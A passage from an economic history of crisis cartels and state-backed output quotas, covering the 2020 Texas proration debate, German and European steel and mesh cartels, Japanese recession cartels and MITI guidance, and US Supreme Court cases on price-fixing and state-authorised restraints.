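The Commission heard dozens of speakers online on 14 April, in a ten-hour session that allowed each three minutes. In slides prepared for the hearing, Scott Sheffield, Pioneer's chief executive, argued that cuts would prevent waste, save jobs and stop a steep decline in Texas production (Sheffield 2020, *Proration Hearing*). He also argued that quotas would protect small and medium-sized producers that might otherwise lose access to buyers. Small firms without pipelines had been in the same position in Oklahoma City ninety years earlier. He answered the objection that quotas would interfere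 with the free market by saying that oil had not had one for decades.

The American Petroleum Institute, which had once supplied data for the monthly forecasts, opposed the request. *The Perils of a Proposal to Prorate Texas Production* (Green, 2020) set out the API's view that markets should determine how much companies produce. The Texas Conservative Coalition Research Institute (2020) opposed a cut of any size on the principle of limited government. Cye Wagner, chair of the Texas Alliance of Energy Producers, thought quotas would do more harm than the cuts companies were already about to make. So the request did not simply divide small producers from large ones, as prorationing often had in 1931.

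The proposal also faced practical objections. Sidley warned that forced cuts could put companies in breach of their loans, leases and minimum-volume shipping contracts. The Commission would also have had to relearn the procedure. A spokesman for Commissioner Christi Craddick told JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, that nobody at the agency had been there in 1972.

After the hearing the Commission set up a task force to consider ways to help producers. American crude then traded at a negative price for the first time, so some contract holders were paying others to take the oil. There was still no majority on the Commission for quotas. On 5 May Sitton withdrew his draft order, saying that "proration is dead", and Christian and Craddick voted to dismiss the companies' request. Sitton voted against dismissal because the Commission had never made the assessment of market demand that the companies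 had asked for, according to Shale Magazine's *Texas RRC Eschews State Mandated Production Cuts*.

Christian gave two main reasons. He wanted companies to decide for themselves how much to cut, and he blamed the crisis mostly on lost demand, which would not return "until people are on the roads and in the skies again". Lost demand doesn't fully explain the decision, because the Commission had cut output when demand fell in the recessions of 1949 and 1954. But Texas had much less influence on the price in 2020. It produced roughly 5 million of the world's 100 million barrels a day, so a 20 percent cut would have removed only about 1 percent of world supply. No import quota protected the American market, and other producers could have replaced Texas oil at home and abroad.

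Quotas might have made more sense as a way to reduce gas flaring. *State Energy Cartels* notes that by 2019, oil producers in west Texas and North Dakota were together burning off more gas than Colombia consumed. Slower drilling would have allowed time to build pipelines, and Texas could have benefited without controlling the world price. *Railroad Commission of Texas Considers Public Comments and Potential Next Steps* (Hays, Baird and Howell, 2020), a law firm's account of the April hearing, lists stricter enforcement of the existing flaring limits among the options the Commission discussed.

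## Crisis cartels and steel quotas in West Germany and the European Community, 1957–2005

West Germany's competition act of 1957 made cartel agreements void in principle. German courts had enforced such agreements for decades, and Hitler's government had forced firms to join them. The act kept several exceptions. Section 4 let firms in a shrinking industry form a crisis cartel, an agreement to cut capacity together, but gave them no power over firms outside the agreement.

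In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, took the opposite approach to steel and imposed compulsory quotas.

### What section 4 allowed

A draft of the act among the papers of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, shows the basic design. An agreement between firms had no legal effect if it could influence production or market conditions by restricting competition, unless the authorities had given permission. Under section 4, the Federal Cartel Office could give permission to manufacturers, but not to traders, on three conditions:

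1. Sales had fallen because of a lasting change in demand. An ordinary recession did not count.
2. The firms needed the agreement to bring their capacity into line with demand in a planned way.
3. The plan took account of the whole economy and the public interest.

Permission normally lasted no more than three years, though the office could renew it.

The second condition separates section 4 from most of the earlier schemes, which cut output without closing plants. Suppose five firms each own a plant that can make 100 units a year, and demand falls permanently to 300. Each unit earns 20 before fixed costs, and a plant costs 1,000 a year to keep open. If the firms share the market equally, each sells 60 units and earns 200. If two plants close, the other three run at full capacity and earn 1,000 each. Their owners could then pay the two other firms 500 a year each and keep about 667 each,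 leaving all five better off without raising the price.

But a firm that closes without such a deal gets nothing, while the four that remain sell 75 units and earn 500 each. So every firm has a reason to wait for another to close. This is the best economic argument for crisis cartels, and a fairly good one.

The case for negotiated closures is weaker if the plants have different costs. Competition tends to close the most expensive plants first, whereas a negotiated plan may close those whose owners bargain badly. The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) took a similar view in its report on 1983 and 1984, arguing that structural change counts as the result of competition only if the firms with the lowest costs survive. Meeting to discuss closures also gives firms an opportunity to discuss prices.

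Under section 8, the economics minister could also permit a cartel that failed the ordinary tests if overriding reasons of the economy and the public interest made it necessary. He could use this power outside declining industries too. According to the Bundeskartellamt report, for instance, the minister allowed drug companies to limit the free samples they gave to doctors. Companies had been handing out far more than doctors needed to try a drug, and the government expected the limit to reduce health costs. The permission first ran to March 1984, and the minister extended it to March 1987 while the government considered a law on samples.

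### The steel-mesh cartel

In May 1983 the Federal Cartel Office approved a crisis cartel of German makers of welded steel mesh, which builders use to reinforce concrete. The cartel's main purpose was to reduce capacity, but the agreement also gave each member a delivery quota and let the members fix prices during the first two years. The office renewed the permission once, and it expired in 1988.

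Quotas and joint prices gave the members some income while they closed plant, but also made Germany a more attractive market for foreign mesh makers. German builders could buy mesh from France, Belgium or the Netherlands, and the cartel had no power under section 4 to stop them.

Baustahlgewebe, a leading German mesh maker, made private agreements with foreign competitors that protected the German cartel from imports. The German permit did not cover these agreements, and European competition law prohibited them. In 1989 the European Commission, the Community's executive, fined fourteen mesh makers from several countries for fixing prices and dividing markets. Baustahlgewebe's fine was 4.5 million ECU (the Community's unit of account, which later became the euro). The company went to court and got the fine reduced to 2.95 million ECU, ten years after the cartel had expired.

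These importers had the same effect as the third firm in the earlier worked example, and the obvious way to deal with them was illegal.

### Why firms seldom applied

The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) approved very few structural crisis cartels in almost fifty years, and they seem to have been a small part of its work. Its report has about ten pages on merger control but less than a page on structural crisis cartels, even though the mesh cartel began in the period it covers.

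Mergers were probably a large part of the explanation. Firms completed and reported 1,081 mergers in 1983 and 1984, and the office prohibited 14. When firms notified it of a merger in advance, the office cleared three-quarters of the cases within a month. A company that bought a competitor could close whichever plant it liked, without persuading the rest of the industry or proving that demand had fallen permanently.

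A crisis cartel had other disadvantages. The members had to agree on who would close, and a firm that expected to outlast its rivals had little reason to help pay for their closures. A firm could also stay out of the cartel, keep its plant and benefit from the members' cuts. If the product was traded across borders, the agreement had to satisfy European law as well as receive German permission.

### Compulsory quotas for steel

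The 1951 treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community allowed much stronger measures. An adviser to the European Court of Justice explained that under Article 58 the Commission could set production quotas if it found the Community in a "period of manifest crisis" and had the assent of the Council, which represented the member governments.

The steel industry had too much capacity in the 1970s. Demand had fallen while costs rose, and most member states were paying subsidies to protect their steelmakers from closures, according to *The Applicability of the ECSC-Cartel Prohibition (Article 65) During a “Manifest Crisis”*, a law review article. From 1977 the Commission asked steel companies to limit their deliveries voluntarily, and Eurofer, their trade association, helped organise the limits. When demand dropped again in 1980, companies stopped complying and prices fell. At the end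 of October the Commission made quotas compulsory.

The system worked like this:

1. The Commission took each firm's output of each group of products in a past reference period.
2. Every quarter it announced a percentage cut for each group and applied it to these figures, which gave the firm's production quota.
3. It also limited how much of this steel the firm could deliver within the Community. The firm had to export or store the rest.
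4. Firms reported their output, and the Commission's inspectors could check their records.
5. A firm that exceeded its quota normally paid 75 ECU for every excess tonne. The rate could double for a large or repeated breach.

Such a fine deterred firms with high running costs more than efficient ones. If steel sells for 300 ECU a tonne, a mill that spends 240 on materials, energy and other running costs gains 60 from an extra tonne, so a fine of 75 makes cheating unprofitable. A more efficient mill with running costs of 200 gains 100, so it still profits from cheating unless the Commission doubles the fine. Cheating was much easier to detect than in the Texas oil fields, since a steelworks can't easily hide what it makes. A firm might therefore exceed its quota openly and argue its case in court.

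Efficient firms could legally produce more by acquiring quotas from other firms. The European Court of Justice's *Cockerill-Sambre v Commission* (1987) shows that firms could make such transfers to match production to demand, after notifying the Commission. If one mill makes a profit of 20 ECU on a tonne and another makes 100, both gain when the second buys the right to produce that tonne for, say, 60, and the steel then comes from the lower-cost mill. Texas oil regulators, by contrast, had tended to shift output towards high-cost wells. The Court insisted that transfers respect the quarterly basis of the quotas, whatever the two firms had agreed, so that the Commission could still supervise the system.

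Firms also disputed which products were in crisis. Thyssen, a large German steelmaker, exceeded a quota and was liable for a fine. It argued before the European Court of Justice that electrical sheet, and the wide strip used to make it, should have been exempt because the Commission had misjudged the state of that market. An industry-wide quota has to define which products it covers, and firms whose own products are selling well have a strong reason to dispute that definition.

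### Klöckner and the problem of new capacity

Klöckner-Werke, another German steelmaker, fought the quotas hardest. Its works at Bremen were relatively modern, and it complained that the Commission had underestimated what it could produce.

Quotas based on past output disadvantage a firm that has recently expanded. Suppose two companies each made 100 units in the reference period, and the Commission cuts both to 70. One has a capacity of 120 and can use 58 percent of it. The other has since built a new mill that raised its capacity to 200, so it can use only 35 percent and must pay for the mill without any additional sales. In the potash and oil schemes, quotas had rewarded owners for building. Quotas based on past output removed that reward, but they also penalised firms that had invested before anyone knew there would be a quota.

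Klöckner brought its general objections to the quotas before the European Court of Justice in *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982). It argued that the Council had not properly assented to them, that every firm was entitled to use a minimum share of its capacity, and that the Commission had ignored the subsidies Klöckner's rivals received. The Court rejected the challenge.

Klöckner also asked for a larger quota under Article 14 of the Commission's decision, a hardship clause for firms in "exceptional difficulties". The Commission refused on 19 October 1981, and nine days later it fined the company for exceeding its quota. Klöckner claimed before the European Court of Justice that the Commission had misunderstood the hardship clause and broken a promise not to fine it, and that the company had acted in an emergency. It lost again in 1983, and the Commission continued to fine it for exceeding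 its quotas.

The Commission had good reason to hold firm, since nearly every steelmaker was in difficulty and any tonne it gave Klöckner had to come from another firm or add to the glut. Other firms brought similar complaints, and European Court of Justice records show that one argued there was no manifest crisis. *A Review of the Steel Quota Cases*, a survey of these disputes, describes the results in its subtitle as a "judicial endorsement" of the Commission's crisis management.

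The Commission did not always win. In a 1991 judgment in the legal database BAILII, judges found that it had kept an unsuitable ratio between the production quota of Peine-Salzgitter, another German steelmaker, and the share the firm could deliver inside the Community. They held that the error was serious enough to make the Community liable. The Commission appealed to the European Court of Justice, asking it to declare part of the company's claims inadmissible and reject the rest.

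The ratio mattered because steel sold for less outside the Community. Suppose two firms each have a production quota of 100 tonnes, and steel sells for 300 a tonne inside the Community and 220 outside. A firm that may deliver 80 tonnes inside and sells the rest outside earns 28,400, while one that may deliver only 60 inside earns 26,800.

### Subsidies and closures

Klöckner had a point about subsidies. Suppose an old mill loses 20 million ECU a year and its government pays it 25 million. The mill stays open and keeps its quota, while an unsubsidised mill with lower costs stands partly idle. Closing the old mill would help the whole industry, but its country would lose the jobs and competitors in other countries would get much of the benefit. Governments therefore had the same reason to wait as the five firms in the earlier example, and they could afford to wait longer. The *Manifest Crisis*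 article on the ECSC cartel prohibition describes international competition as having "degenerated" under these subsidies.

Quotas probably made it easier for firms to put off closures, because they supported prices and guaranteed weak firms a share of the market. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the subsidies, which had begun earlier. The Commission responded by tying quotas and subsidies together. From 1981 it allowed new aid only to firms with plans to cut capacity, and in 1983 it asked for closures totalling nearly 27 million tonnes a year. The steel scheme now had a plan for shrinking the industry, which section 4 had required of German cartels from the start.

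The Commission's first quota decision was due to run for eight months, until June 1981. The Commission kept renewing the system, and the last quotas expired in June 1988.

Some of the consequences lasted longer. The Italian company Finsider, already in liquidation, was still disputing a fine in 1994 (European Court of Justice, *Società Finanziaria Siderurgica Finsider SpA v Commission of the European Communities*, 1994). Steelmakers had also got used to meeting. *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (European Commission, 1990), in a cartel case about stainless steel, notes that Eurofer had played an active role during the crisis and that special-steel producers often held separate "Z Club" meetings alongside those of a Eurofer committee. In a later case about steel beams, the European Commission found that the industry still called beams "Category III", their name under the expired quotas.

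Both cases were about cartels, and they fit Alexander's suggestion that a temporary suspension of antitrust law in the United States had made later collusion easier, though a shared vocabulary is not evidence of collusion.

### The end of the German exception

In the 1970s Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, proposed a special European regulation for crisis cartels, but it was never adopted. The Commission instead considered agreements one at a time under the general competition rules. It approved joint capacity cuts by makers of synthetic fibres in 1984 and by Dutch brick makers in 1994.

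Germany abolished its own exception for crisis cartels in 2005, mainly because of a European reform that took effect in May 2004. National authorities now had to follow European law in deciding whether to permit or prohibit an agreement that affected trade between member states. The reform also ended the system of applying for permission, so firms had to judge for themselves whether an agreement met the European conditions. In a paper sent to the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government called changes to national law overdue and said that the differences between the two systems were creating uncertainty for firms. By then, a German crisis permit would have been useful only in a local market, and few industries with serious overcapacity sell only locally.

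### Irish beef

Ireland's beef processors tested the European rules. A 1998 study found far too much slaughtering capacity and recommended a large cut in the number of processors. In 2002 ten processors formed the Beef Industry Development Society. Its members had about 93 percent of the market and planned to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity.

Some processors would close, agreeing not to compete for two years and not to sell their plants for beef processing. The remaining firms would pay them through a levy of €2 for each animal up to a firm's usual volume and €11 for each one above it. A firm that normally slaughtered 50,000 cattle would pay €100,000 for them and €110,000 for another 10,000. The plan set no production quotas, but the levy made it expensive to win business from another processor.

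Ireland's competition authority sued, and the Irish High Court sided with the processors in 2006, but the case reached the European Court of Justice on appeal. In November 2008 the European court ruled that the arrangement had the object of restricting competition, whatever its members hoped to achieve, so the authority did not have to prove that prices had risen. The processors could still try to show that the plan improved efficiency, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, went no further than necessary and left enough competition, but they gave up trying in 2011.

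The Commission advised the Irish courts on these conditions. *Competition law enforcement* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes the Commission's premise: firms cannot use a crisis cartel to remove excess capacity in an economic downturn, and market forces are supposed to do that instead. The Commission also explained its approach to an international forum in February 2011, and its paper appears in the OECD's *Crisis Cartels* with others from Germany, Ireland and Japan. In theory, firms can still carry out a planned reduction of lasting overcapacity, but they have to justify it themselves, without the certainty of a permit.

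Oxera's *Crisis cartels* notes that authorities became more willing to allow cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of this cooperation was meant to increase supplies of scarce goods such as medicines. But in spring 2020 the Commission also let producers of milk, potatoes and flowers agree for up to six months on steps to stabilise their markets, and let dairy farmers plan their output together.

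## Recession cartels and ministry guidance in Japan, 1953–1999

Japan also legalised crisis cartels in the 1950s, and its firms used them more than West German firms did. During the postwar occupation, American officials had pushed through the Antimonopoly Act of 1947, which banned almost every kind of cartel. This was a sharp reversal, since a 1931 law had let a minister impose a cartel's rules on firms outside it. A new agency, the Fair Trade Commission, enforced the act. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) regarded it as an obstacle.

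The occupation ended in April 1952, and parliament relaxed the Anti-Monopoly Act the following year. Marquis and Seryo (2014), in *The 2013 Amendments to Japan’s Anti-Monopoly Act*, repeat another scholar's description of the 1953 amendment as a "strategic retreat" by the act's supporters, who gave up part of the law to save the rest. The supporters had reason to worry, since the government had abolished the securities commission within three months of the occupation's end.

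### Recession cartels and rationalisation cartels

The amendment let producers form a recession cartel, which could limit output, sales, capacity or prices. Yoshikawa (1983), in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, gives three conditions:

1. The price of the product had fallen below its average cost of production.
2. Most of the producers' business was in danger.
3. The firms could not easily solve the problem by cutting their own costs.

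A recession cartel needed the Fair Trade Commission's approval and had no power over outsiders. The Commission often published the members' names and what they had agreed to limit, and outsiders could object at a public hearing.

The first condition was easier to meet in an industry that had built too much capacity. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 a month to keep open, plus 20 for each unit it makes. Its average cost is 30 at 100 units a month and 40 at 50 units. If the price is 35, the factory makes a profit at 100 units, but at 50 its owner can show that the price is below average cost.

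Iyori's *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan* (1973) traces the exemptions to a West German bill of 1951. But unlike West Germany's crisis cartels, Japanese recession cartels dealt with ordinary recessions, and most just cut output for a few months. Iyori lists 39 that the commission approved between 1956 and 1972. Thirty lasted a year or less, and only four fixed prices. The members included makers of cameras, car tyres and mashed potato flakes.

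Makers of stainless steel, cardboard liner and graphite electrodes all had recession cartels in the 1960s and again in the early 1970s. Firms kept adding capacity between recessions because they expected the market to keep growing, and the prospect of a cartel in the next slump probably made expansion less risky.

Firms could form a rationalisation cartel without a recession, to cut costs or improve quality, for example by standardising products or sharing warehouses. Like a recession cartel, it needed the commission's approval, but it could last much longer. From 1955 to 1972, eight steelmakers agreed on how much scrap metal to buy and what to pay for it, renewing their agreement thirteen times. Their cartel didn't limit steel output, but it may well have held down scrap dealers' earnings.

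### A thousand cartels, mostly of small firms

The number of exempt cartels peaked at 1,079 in 1966, but Iyori's list shows only 16 recession cartels in force that March. Nearly all the rest came under special laws that parliament had passed for particular trades, usually at a ministry's request. In most cases, the firms dealt with the ministry in charge of their industry, which then consulted or notified the Fair Trade Commission.

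Iyori counts 976 exempt cartels in March 1972, of which 776 were among small and medium-sized firms, 177 were among exporters, and 23 were among everyone else. Many of the export cartels had been requested by foreign governments that wanted Japan to limit its exports.

Under the main small-business law, the government could also protect a trade's cartel by regulating every firm in the trade, including firms that had not joined. Large manufacturers in a recession cartel could not get this protection. The law generally covered factories with fewer than 300 workers and shops with no more than 50. A similar law applied to barbers, beauty parlours and laundries.

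The small-business cartels were much harder to end than the recession cartels. By 1972, 334 of the 604 cartels under the main small-business law had lasted more than five years, as had all 123 under the law for barbers and similar trades. Ohata and Kurosawa explain many small-business cartels as political compensation to firms whose large suppliers had cartels. Politicians also had reason to keep these cartels because small shopkeepers were a large group of voters.

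Outsiders did not always obey, even when the government had legal power over them. In the 1950s it banned cotton spinning on unregistered spindles and allocated foreign currency for raw cotton according to how many registered spindles a firm had, but it never properly enforced the ban. Tiny firms bought cotton from other mills and spun it illegally. *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (Miwa and Ramseyer 2002), a sceptical study of MITI's power, reports that by 1961 hundreds of these firms were producing nearly 15 percent of the industry's output.

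In 1963 the Fair Trade Commission tried to measure how much of the economy all these agreements covered. It found some kind of cartel or officially recommended cutback in products that made up 28 percent of the value of manufacturers' shipments, or about 20 percent excluding export agreements. In textiles the share was 78 percent. These figures measure only coverage, since they count a product whether the agreement had cut output deeply or hardly at all.

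### Cutting output by recommendation

MITI could ask firms to produce less without a cartel law. In 1952, before the recession exemption existed, the price of cotton yarn was falling, and MITI recommended that the large spinning mills together produce no more than 150,000 bales a month. It also gave each mill its own maximum. The mills had no legal duty to comply, but MITI announced that it would cut the raw cotton imports of any mill that refused. All the mills complied, and Yoshikawa reports that the price soon stabilised.

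Administrative guidance of this kind was faster than applying to the Fair Trade Commission, and MITI could argue that no cartel existed because each firm was only following official advice. In most of the well-known cases, though, the firms had asked for the advice. Guidance also came with fewer conditions, since nobody had to show that the price was below average cost or publish the terms.

Iyori's figures suggest that guidance was the main substitute for recession cartels until the mid-1960s:

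| Year | Recession cartels | Cutbacks recommended by a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 33 |
| 1962 | 2 | 12 |
| 1965 | 18 | 1 |
| 1972 | 13 | 0 |

By 1965 many industries were using the formal procedure instead of the informal one, so that year's rise in recession cartels doesn't mean that Japan had become more lenient. MITI had compromised with the Fair Trade Commission in 1964, partly because it was losing control of imports. The share of imports that firms could buy without restriction had risen from 44 percent in 1960 to 92 percent in 1963.

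### The Sumitomo Metal dispute

Steel was an exception to this change. In early 1965, when demand was weak, the six largest steelmakers discussed cutting output together. They could have applied for a recession cartel, but it would not have bound its members. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, the steelmakers hoped MITI's endorsement would protect them from prosecution and make them all keep to the agreement.

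On 12 July the six presidents agreed to limit production from July to September to 90 percent of its rate between October 1964 and March 1965. Sumitomo Metal accepted its share reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than the others, so it wanted the quotas to cover only steel for the domestic market. Klöckner later made a similar complaint about the European steel quotas.

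In November, while the limits were still in force and still covered exports, Sumitomo announced that it would stop cooperating. MITI ordered it to keep to its quota. On 19 November Sahashi Shigeru, MITI's top official, said the ministry would restrict Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their blast furnaces. MITI still controlled coal imports because the ruling party depended on votes from mining villages. Sumitomo replied that it would sue if MITI did so.

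MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal was weak. Sumitomo had two months' coal in reserve and planned to exceed its quota by about 10 percent. If MITI allowed it only enough coal for the quota, the reserve could cover the extra production for about twenty months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut Sumitomo's coal by a third. Even then, the company could have imported pig iron, which was unrestricted.

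MITI gave Sumitomo enough coal for its full quota. In early December 1965 the ministry said it would consider exempting exports from the limits, and in January 1966 the two sides settled on that basis. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons in the last three months of 1965. The industry did not count the 55,000 tons that Sumitomo had exported and deducted only the other 33,000 from the company's next quota.

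Most accounts in English nevertheless say Sumitomo gave in. The legal scholar Frank Upham, whose 1987 book Miwa and Ramseyer dispute at length, stresses that Sumitomo's president visited the other steelmakers in December to promise cooperation. Upham regards the concessions as minor. Yoshikawa also says Sumitomo had to yield, but puts the dispute in 1975.

Miwa and Ramseyer worked from newspaper reports of the time, and their version is more convincing. Sumitomo won its main demand, though it accepted a domestic quota and made up for part of its excess. Later events also support their version. When demand recovered in the summer of 1966, Sumitomo's president said the company would not comply if the industry extended the limits into October, and MITI ended them in August, a month early.

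### The oil prosecutions

The Fair Trade Commission was poorly placed to resist MITI. Seven of its first twelve chairmen came from the Ministry of Finance, and by custom one of its five commissioners came from MITI. From 1953 to 1958, while parliament was weakening the Antimonopoly Act, a MITI official on temporary transfer held an important post at the commission. He later became MITI's top official. When the commission resisted a merger of two large steelmakers in 1968, ruling-party politicians threatened to reorganise it.

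Public opinion changed in 1973, when oil prices rose sharply and supermarkets ran out of toilet paper and detergent. Newspapers reported that oil companies were fixing prices. The commission had already told them several times to stop, and in February 1974 it asked prosecutors to bring criminal charges against twelve oil companies and their trade association, the first time it had sought criminal penalties for a cartel.

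The companies argued that they had followed MITI's guidance, which a 1962 law on the oil industry authorised. In September 1980 the Tokyo High Court rejected this defence and convicted the twelve companies and their executives of fixing prices. It fined the companies between 1.5 million and 2.5 million yen and gave the executives suspended prison sentences of four to ten months. The court also ruled that the trade association had acted illegally by telling refineries how much oil each could process, but acquitted it because it had good reason to believe this was lawful. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the price-fixing convictions, except those of two companies and one executive.

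Guidance therefore didn't make a cartel legal, though it could excuse someone who had relied on it. The High Court accepted guidance that a ministry addressed to each company separately and objected to guidance that invited companies to act together, so Miwa and Ramseyer go too far when they conclude that following MITI's informal instructions was a crime. The two kinds of guidance could be hard to tell apart in practice, because a ministry that gives each of ten refineries its own limit has also set a limit for the industry. Much would depend on whether the refineries had agreed on the figures beforehand.

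Prosecutors charged no MITI officials, although the ministry had been involved in the cartel. In 1975 MITI adopted a milder method, publishing quarterly forecasts of demand for particular products and encouraging firms to adjust their output. Texas had also relied on official forecasts but had turned them into legal quotas.

The scandal also led to a stronger Antimonopoly Act in 1977. Until then the commission could order a cartel to stop but could not take away its profits. The revised law required it to impose a surcharge, which Takigawa (2002), in *The Prospect of Antitrust Law and Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, considers crucial to making the ban on cartels effective. The rate for manufacturers was initially low, at 2 percent of sales. A cartel that raised prices by 10 percent without losing customers could pay the surcharge and keep more than three-quarters of the extra revenue.

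### Whether MITI could compel anyone

Many scholars have credited MITI with directing Japanese industry. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson called its control over foreign currency the most important instrument it ever had, because firms that needed imports could not risk offending it. Weinstein (1993) had already raised the question of how much MITI really controlled in the subtitle of a working paper, *Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan (1957-1988)*. Miwa and Ramseyer answer that MITI had few subsidies to offer, no general power to punish firms that ignored it, and no support from the courts when it tried to use its power in one area to enforce policy in another.

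While Sumitomo was resisting the steel quotas, the oil refiner Idemitsu refused to follow its own industry's limits. MITI pleaded and negotiated with Idemitsu but never threatened it, and dropped the limits in 1966. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI had acted illegally by refusing an export permit for a trade fair in China. MITI had wanted to avoid American retaliation, but the export law let it consider only direct economic reasons. In a later case, the courts convicted the mayor of a Tokyo suburb for refusing to supply water to a developer who would not give money to local schools.

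These rulings all came after the Sumitomo dispute, so a company in 1965 could not have been sure of winning. Upham thought it would have had difficulty because the import law was so vague.

The cotton cutback of 1952 is a more serious problem for Miwa and Ramseyer. They say that, to their knowledge, MITI had never threatened to use its import powers in this way before 1965. Yoshikawa, citing the Fair Trade Commission's history, describes such a threat in 1952, and the mills complied. The 1952 and 1965 cases are compatible if MITI's power depended on what firms needed from it. A spinning mill in 1952 could not easily do without imported cotton. By 1965 most imports were unrestricted, and Sumitomo had a stock of coal and an alternative to it.

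Miwa and Ramseyer also argue that Japanese voters repeatedly chose a party that opposed economic planning, but that party's governments permitted more than a thousand cartels. The large number of small-business cartels better fits another of their claims, that elected governments generally use regulation to benefit their supporters.

There is less evidence on whether the cartels changed output or prices for long. The recovery in yarn prices in 1952 suggests they had some effect, but prices might have recovered anyway. Ohata and Kurosawa conclude that authorised cartels tended to sustain firms that would otherwise have left the market, the opposite of the policy's original aim. They add that the cartels became much less effective once trade was freer and materials prices in Japan moved closer to world prices.

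### The depressed-industries laws

Recession cartels were of little use to industries in which demand would not recover. After the oil price rises of the 1970s, producers of materials such as aluminium faced high costs and slower growth. A 1978 law let MITI instruct firms in these industries to scrap surplus equipment together and exempted the firms from the Antimonopoly Act. The resulting cartels were closer to the West German crisis cartel than recession cartels were, except that in Japan the ministry took the initiative. From 1978 to 1982, firms formed 25 cartels under the new law and eight ordinary recession cartels.

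Parliament replaced the law in 1983 with one that gave MITI a larger role, allowing it to draw up plans for firms to merge, sell their products jointly or let one company take over another's production. The new law covered aluminium, synthetic fibres, fertiliser, paper and petrochemicals. By June MITI had plans ready under which ethylene, fertiliser and aluminium firms were to cut production and make some of their output jointly. These arrangements were no longer automatically exempt from the Antimonopoly Act, so MITI and the Fair Trade Commission agreed to consult each other in advance to settle any conflicts.

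The American trade representative, William Brock, worried that the 1983 law would make it harder for foreign firms to enter the Japanese market. Such a barrier would have kept imports from replacing the output that Japanese firms cut.

### The end of the exemption

The 1983 law was the last of its kind, as MITI's minister had said it should be. The number of exempt cartels in manufacturing halved in the second half of the 1980s. The last rationalisation cartel dated from 1982 and the last recession cartel from 1989.

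The United States blamed its large trade deficit with Japan partly on Japan's lenient cartel policy and pressed for change. In talks that began in 1989, Japan promised to enforce the Antimonopoly Act more strictly and, according to *The Intersection of Industrial Policy and Competition* (Matsushita 1996), to avoid excessive use of administrative guidance. Japan's long slump in the 1990s also led many officials and business leaders to conclude that the industries most sheltered from competition were holding the economy back.

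In July 1997 parliament abolished or amended about 20 of the special laws. It removed the exemptions for recession and rationalisation cartels in July 1999, ten years after anyone had last used either. A few exemptions survived, mainly in insurance and transport.

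## How US courts and economists came to judge state-backed restraints, 1940–2015

The United States pressed Japan to enforce its own ban on cartels, but American governments had authorised many output limits, including crop quotas and the Texas oil allowables. In a series of cases beginning in 1940, the Supreme Court worked out who could authorise such limits and how closely officials had to supervise them. Economists later asked why governments authorised these limits.

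### Surplus gasoline

In early 1935 small refiners in Texas, Oklahoma and nearby states were making gasoline that they could neither store nor sell through regular outlets, so they sold it for whatever it would bring. The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940) describes how large oil companies took this gasoline off the market. A committee surveyed the surplus every month and usually found 600 to 800 railway tank cars of it. Each large company picked one or more small refiners as its "dancing partners" and bought their surplus at the going price. The companies signed no contract with one another, and a company that refused to buy faced no penalty.

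Buying a small surplus could support the price of much more gasoline. Most of the large companies' contracts with wholesalers tied prices to the spot price, the price for prompt delivery, although prosecutors put spot sales at less than 5 percent of the gasoline sold in the Midwest. Suppose the companies sell 100 million gallons a month under such contracts, and a surplus of 5 million gallons would lower the spot price by one cent a gallon. If they buy the surplus at 5 cents a gallon and discard it, they lose $250,000 but avoid losing $1 million on their other sales.

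The spot price for the cheapest grade rose in ten steps between March and June 1935. The companies attributed the rise to the Connally Act, which had just cut off hot oil, and offered to show that prices had risen by as much in late 1934, when officials had briefly controlled hot oil. The Court replied that it was enough for the companies' buying to have contributed to the rise.

The companies had some reason to think the government approved. In 1934 the official in charge of the oil industry's code had approved four similar buying programmes and asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, to organise committees to end price wars. Arnott's committees set up the 1935 programme, and a planning committee under the code paid some of its expenses. But the companies never got formal approval for the programme. They began buying in March, nearly three months before the Schechter ruling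 ended the codes, and continued into 1936.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five executives. Justice Douglas wrote that the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had known about the programme and "winked at" it, because the companies had not followed the approval procedure set by Congress. Any approval would also have expired with the Recovery Act in June 1935. Japanese judges treated an oil trade association more leniently in 1980.

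The Court also refused to consider whether the prices were reasonable or the industry needed help, because it held that all price-fixing agreements were illegal whatever their purpose. Judges therefore did not have to decide which of these agreements were reasonable, a task Taft had likened to setting sail on a "sea of doubt". Writing in 2026 about agreements among AI developers to slow their progress, the law firm Holland & Knight puts agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output in the same category.

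### Raisins and the power of the states

California took a different route to a higher price for raisins. Growers in one part of the state produced almost all the raisins Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how a state law let them limit sales:

1. Ten growers could petition a state commission, which held a public hearing.
2. If the commission agreed, a committee drawn mainly from the growers' nominees drafted a programme. The commission could change it and had to approve it after another hearing.
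3. The programme took effect if 65 percent of the growers, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented. It then bound everyone, with fines and possible imprisonment for violators.

The 1940 programme let growers sell only 30 percent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels. Half the crop went into a pool that the committee would sell gradually, and at least 20 percent went into a surplus pool, mostly for by-products. The price growers received rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more as soon as the programme began.

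Suppose a grower had 100 tons of standard raisins, worth $4,500 at the old price. At $55 a ton, the 30 tons for ordinary sale brought in $1,650, less $75 in fees. The committee also paid advances of about $50 a ton for the next 50 tons and $25 a ton for the last 20, or $3,000 in all. The grower received about $4,575 and might get more when the committee sold the pooled raisins. The committee relied on federal loans of $5.1 million, secured by 109,000 tons of raisins. Without such loans, growers would have had to wait for most of their money, and fewer might have consented.

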